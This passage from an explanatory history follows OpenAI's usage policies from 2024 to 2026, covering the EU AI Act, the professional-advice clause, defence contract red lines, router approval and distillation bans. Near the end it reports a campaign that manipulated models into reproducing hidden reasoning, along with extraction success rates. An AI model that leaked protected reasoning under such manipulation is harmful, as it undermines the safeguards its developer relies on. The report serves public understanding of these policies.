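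OpenAI has since published more about enforcement, including regular reports on misuse that began in 2024. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its policies. The violations included covert influence campaigns, scams and malicious cyber activity. By then OpenAI also let users appeal if they thought it had made a mistake. The reports describe individual cases in much more detail than OpenAI's 2022 reference to "hundreds of actors". But a count of disrupted networks doesn't measure the share of violations OpenAI catches, and it reveals little about everyday breaches such as a GPT that gives medical advice.

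### The revision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI revised the universal policies to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. The first bans in the European Union's AI Act took effect four days later. Article 5 of the act prohibits eight practices that the EU considers unacceptably risky.

OpenAI appears to have added those eight practices to its first rule, on obeying the law. In January 2024 that rule was a single sentence with a few examples. *ARES* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing weaknesses in AI models, reproduces a later version with eleven examples. The first three cover the old ground of privacy, regulated activity and illegal activity. The other eight correspond one for one to the practices banned by the act:

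- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques
- exploiting vulnerabilities related to age, disability or social and economic circumstances
- building facial recognition databases without consent
- identifying people in public in real time from their faces or other biometric data
- scoring people on their social behaviour
- predicting crime from a person's traits alone
- inferring emotions at work or in education
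- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions

The paper doesn't date this version, but the text is very probably from January 2025. It keeps the structure of the 2024 rules, which OpenAI abandoned in October 2025, and the changelog lists only one revision in between.

The connection with the AI Act is also an inference, since the changelog entry doesn't mention the Act, but the evidence is strong. The timing fits, the lists match, and OpenAI's help page for customers, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, lists the same eight practices and refers readers to the usage policies for further explanation.

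OpenAI's wording is sometimes stricter than the law. The act lets police identify people in public in real time when this is strictly necessary to find a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or identify suspects in certain crimes. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which adapts OpenAI's policy for safety tests, includes the corresponding rule without these exceptions, but it keeps the act's exception for inferring emotions at work or in education for medical or safety reasons.

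The revision also left some doubt about whether the eight practices were prohibited for customers outside Europe. The policy presented avoiding them as examples of complying with "applicable laws", and OpenAI tells customers on its help page to avoid what the act prohibits if they are located or established in the EU. But each example was a direct instruction with no geographical limit. On a literal reading, an American employer that used the API to infer its workers' moods broke OpenAI's policy even if it broke no law where it operated.

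## One policy for all products, and the return of approval, 2025 to 2026

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its separate lists of rules for ordinary users, API developers and GPT builders with one list for everybody. The text was online by 3 October, the date on a printout of OpenAI's page. The only reason OpenAI gave in its changelog was that it wanted a universal set of policies across its products.

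### The single list

OpenAI grouped its bans under four aims: protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping minors safe and empowering people. Several bans that had applied only to people building products now applied to anyone with a ChatGPT account. These bans covered political campaigning and lobbying, academic dishonesty, and tailored advice without a licensed professional.

For ordinary users, this was stricter than the layered policy of January 2024. Read literally, the new list's ban on "any use" for lobbying again prohibited asking ChatGPT for a letter urging a legislator to support a bill. The ban came under a general rule against manipulating people, so OpenAI could argue that it was never aimed at honest letters, but the text made no exception for them.

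OpenAI also dropped some rules for builders. It removed the ban on sexually explicit tools and kept only narrower bans on sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, sexual material involving minors, and exposing minors to sexual content. A company could now offer erotic fiction to adults without breaking the usage policies, though the model might still refuse to write it. The list also had no rule against open-ended or romantic chatbots.

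The October 2025 text also omits the earlier rule that chatbots must reveal they are AI and the requirement to disclose AI use in professional advice, which TechRound quotes. A bot that claimed to be human might still break the ban on deceit and impersonation, but developers no longer had to disclose that a bot was AI.

OpenAI also dropped the exemption that had let some researchers test its safeguards, and added a ban on "unsolicited safety testing".

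OpenAI still banned the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, but it no longer presented these bans as examples of obeying applicable law. This made clear that they also applied to customers outside Europe. For example, an American employer that used the API to infer its workers' moods now broke the policy unless it had a medical or safety reason.

### The dispute over professional advice

Soon after the policy took effect, posts on social media misread a rule for customers as a change in the model and claimed that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal and medical advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health AI team, denied this on X, saying ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would keep helping people understand legal and health information. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) confirmed that ChatGPT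 would still draft a contract on request.

Several outlets also reported that the rule was old. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* pointed to similar wording in earlier versions, and KnowTechie quoted the previous ban on "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" without a qualified person involved. They were right about the wording, but the earlier rule had applied only to builders. It was unclear whether the new rule restricted a person asking about their own rash, because it banned the "provision" of tailored advice, and someone who asks for advice isn't obviously providing it.

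Lawyers mostly read the clause as protection for OpenAI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg that the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as it could to the user. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel agreed but doubted that the clause would be enough in court. He thought it might let OpenAI countersue a user who accused it of malpractice. He also thought it would mainly hurt people who represent themselves in court, since they would still ask ChatGPT. Anthony Davis of FisherBroyles noted that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give advice, which the clause helps OpenAI deny.

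*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, also described the change as an attempt to limit liability and discussed it alongside new state laws. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed professional has read and approved them, and Illinois bans AI therapy without a licensed professional.

OpenAI did not answer Bloomberg's question about its intent. Concern about liability is a plausible explanation, but it is also plausible that OpenAI copied a rule for developers into a list that applied to everyone, without considering how other users would read it. OpenAI's actions a year later favour the second explanation.

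### The revision of November 2026

OpenAI published the next version on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. The main differences are these:

| Subject | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | No "provision" of tailored advice without a licensed professional | No building or offering tools that give others such advice without one |
| High-stakes automation | Human review of decisions in 13 listed areas | Human review of actions, in areas "such as" those listed |
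| Young people | One list of bans | Separate lists on sexual exploitation and on teenagers' use |
| Government security work | Approval for national security and intelligence | Approval for law enforcement as well |
| Exceptions | No general provision | Case by case, for named partners |
| Passing on model access | No rule | Prior approval |
| Training other models | No rule in the usage policies | Detailed ban |

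The rules on political campaigning and adult content for adults did not change.

OpenAI said in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) that it had "clarified" its restrictions on training other models, its protections for children and teenagers, and its requirements for high-stakes uses. It said the national security principles it had incorporated already existed. Some of the changes it called clarifications went further than that.

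It is most accurate for young people. OpenAI added sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) to its bans and broadened its general wording on child sexual abuse. It also added a separate heading for use by teenagers, but most of the bans under it, such as those on promoting unhealthy dieting or shaming a minor's body, were already in the 2025 text. The policy now mentions age-appropriate safeguards. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, age prediction and a set of principles for how its models should treat users under 18.

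The high-stakes rule changed more. In 2025 OpenAI banned automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The 2026 rule covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The broader wording matters for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. If an agent submits a visa application, its developer could argue under the old wording that the immigration office made the decision, but the new wording requires human review of the submission itself. The rule doesn't specify who must review it, so the applicant's own check before submission may be enough.

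OpenAI narrowed the advice clause to people "building or offering AI tools" that advise others, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT whether to sign a lease clearly doesn't break it. This also weakens the countersuit that Roberts imagined, at least against someone who only sought advice for themselves. If OpenAI wrote the 2025 clause mainly to move liability onto individual users, it gave up much of the benefit within about a year. Someone without a licence who sells advice written with ChatGPT may also fall outside the new clause, because they are offering advice and not a tool, but the ban on illicit services could still apply.

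OpenAI also barred customers from suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials. California has had a similar law since January 2026. Neither the changelog nor the summary names the advice clause, although it affected far more people than most of the revisions they list.

### The agreement with the Defense Department

The new national security provisions follow a contract of 27 February 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified systems of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, listed three prohibited uses of the technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

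The contract language OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. It allows use for "all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had failed to reach its own deal with the department. It doubted that the contracts it had seen would uphold two of the same red lines, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that its safeguards did not depend on the contract's wording alone. It would keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. It would also run the models only in the cloud, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI said the contract referred to the laws and policies then in force, so the government could not widen the permitted uses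 by changing them later. It added that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

The cloud argument is the most concrete of these, because cloud deployment lets OpenAI monitor how its models are used. It is weaker as a guarantee, since a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a remote model. OpenAI also opposed the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

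OpenAI and the department amended the surveillance terms on 2 March. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The added text prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, which the original did not mention. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service. The amended ban still applies only to intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the department gathers incidentally while monitoring foreigners.

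### From principles to policy

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) said that David Kris, a national security expert, had helped run the drafting, and that the company was expanding its government work in cyber defence and biosecurity. It also said the restrictions in the defence agreement were "consistent with" the principles.

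On weapons, that depends on how one reads the February red line. In the principles, OpenAI rules out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but people need not approve every action. They must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration. An officer could therefore set those limits and let a system choose targets within them. Many people would call that system an autonomous weapon, and on a plain reading, the red line would forbid using OpenAI's technology to direct it.

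OpenAI doesn't categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations. It argues that the same capability may be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose, and that accountable democratic governments should make the hard choices about force. It promises closer scrutiny for systems that automate much of the targeting process, and says human judgement must be real, since a reviewer may defer to a machine or lack time to check it. These are sensible tests, but outsiders will have trouble seeing how OpenAI applies them. The company expects its rulings to build up like "case law" and promises to share them with its staff, subject to legal and security limits, but it makes no similar promise to the public.

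In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) committed $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to the public bodies that supervise government use of AI.

The November usage policy made the principles binding on customers. It kept the October 2025 requirement for approval of national security and intelligence work and extended it to law enforcement. The policy has no exception for paperwork, so a police force may need approval even to summarise its reports.

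OpenAI also explained for the first time how it could permit uses that the list forbids. Under the heading "OpenAI-approved use", it may exempt a partner from certain restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The exemption covers only that partner and that use. The policy still bans developing, procuring or using weapons, but the ban may no longer bind every customer. Klyman had warned of such separate terms in 2024. OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the exemptions it grants. Even with an exemption, all national security and law enforcement customers must follow the principles on human judgement, mass domestic surveillance and evasion of oversight.

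### Approval for routers and gateways

Approval also returned for some private businesses, which now need OpenAI's permission before giving third parties direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI named model routers and AI gateways as examples. These services let a developer reach models from many companies through one account. Approved providers must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any concerns and enforce the rules consistently across their services. OpenAI's reason was that safeguards should be consistent wherever people reach its models.

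This approval requirement is much narrower than the review OpenAI ran from 2020 to 2022. An ordinary application doesn't need approval just because it uses a model to power its own features. It may be unclear whether a product that offers little more than a chat box connected to GPT needs approval.

The rule addresses a weakness in monitoring. A router's traffic may look to OpenAI like one customer's when it comes from thousands of people, and someone banned from OpenAI's own service could regain access through the router. In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described this problem in a joint advisory, which said Chinese AI companies had used third-party aggregators that hid users' details, as well as a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Requiring approval gives OpenAI some control over legitimate routers, but people running illicit proxies are unlikely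 to apply for it.

### The limits on training other models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a new model on its answers. CNAS (2026), a think tank, notes that developers often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI has offered customers tools for it. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

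In Senate testimony in April 2026, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, described the most detailed case then public, in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity, and all three American companies treated it as a breach of their terms of service. The September advisory named the same three Chinese developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and claimed that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

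OpenAI's business terms already prohibited using output to develop competing models, subject to exceptions, and banned "model extraction or stealing attacks". *Distilling the arguments down*, a newsletter post on AI and copyright, quotes a similar ban in the consumer terms and observes that AI companies have relied on contract law against distillation far more than on intellectual property law. In the post's account, the companies complain that customers used the models in ways the terms forbade, so the exact terms matter a great deal.

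The November policy is far more specific. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to help train a model intended as an alternative to OpenAI's own, whether by:

- writing training data, tasks or grading criteria
- building the simulated environments in which a model learns by trial and error
- scoring, ranking or correcting the new model's answers
- choosing which data to keep.

The ban applies even to contractors that don't train models themselves, so a data-labelling firm breaks the policy if it uses GPT to rank answers for another AI company. Customers may still use OpenAI's models for research and to test other models, but they may not later use the test results to train a substitute. Any express permission in a customer's contract still applies.

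"Clarified" fairly describes the core of this rule, because a developer who filtered training data with GPT was arguably already using its output to build a competitor. The word is less accurate for the detailed duties on contractors and suppliers, which are much less open to interpretation than the old wording was.

OpenAI justifies the restriction on safety grounds, because distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument. The worry is reasonable, since a copied model may help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. But the rule protects OpenAI's business more directly than it protects the public, because it depends on whether the new model competes with OpenAI's, not on how dangerous it is. It bans a competing model even if that model has excellent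 safeguards, and it may not cover a dangerous specialist model that replaces no OpenAI product, though other clauses could.

The policy also bans extracting "protected reasoning", the internal record a model makes while working through a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, described a campaign that began in July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

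On 20 November, the day the new policy took effect, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a Chinese report on the post, *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026), OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on different material. Students that learned from exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those that saw only summaries and final answers. This supports hiding the reasoning, but it doesn't show that rival developers are less careful with the capabilities they gain. 新智元 also reported that OpenAI was banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts a week and had called on Congress to act.

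Technical defences have made extraction much harder. The developer O'Shei (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objected that hiding the reasoning harms honest customers, who pay for it. The reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it may let a faulty agent run for longer.

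Other critics question the campaign against distillation itself. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accused Washington of a double standard for defending American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use while calling Chinese training on American outputs an attack. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* described distillation as a standard technique and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area, and noted that Elon Musk's xAI had distilled from OpenAI. LawAI questioned the common assumption that distillation is theft. By then, a House committee had advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

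These objections don't make the clause invalid, since a company can set conditions on its service that copyright law would not impose, but they do affect how far the clause reaches. A contract binds only those who accept it, and a developer who gets GPT's answers through a proxy may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI can close any accounts it finds, but it would probably need new legislation to do much more against such a developer.
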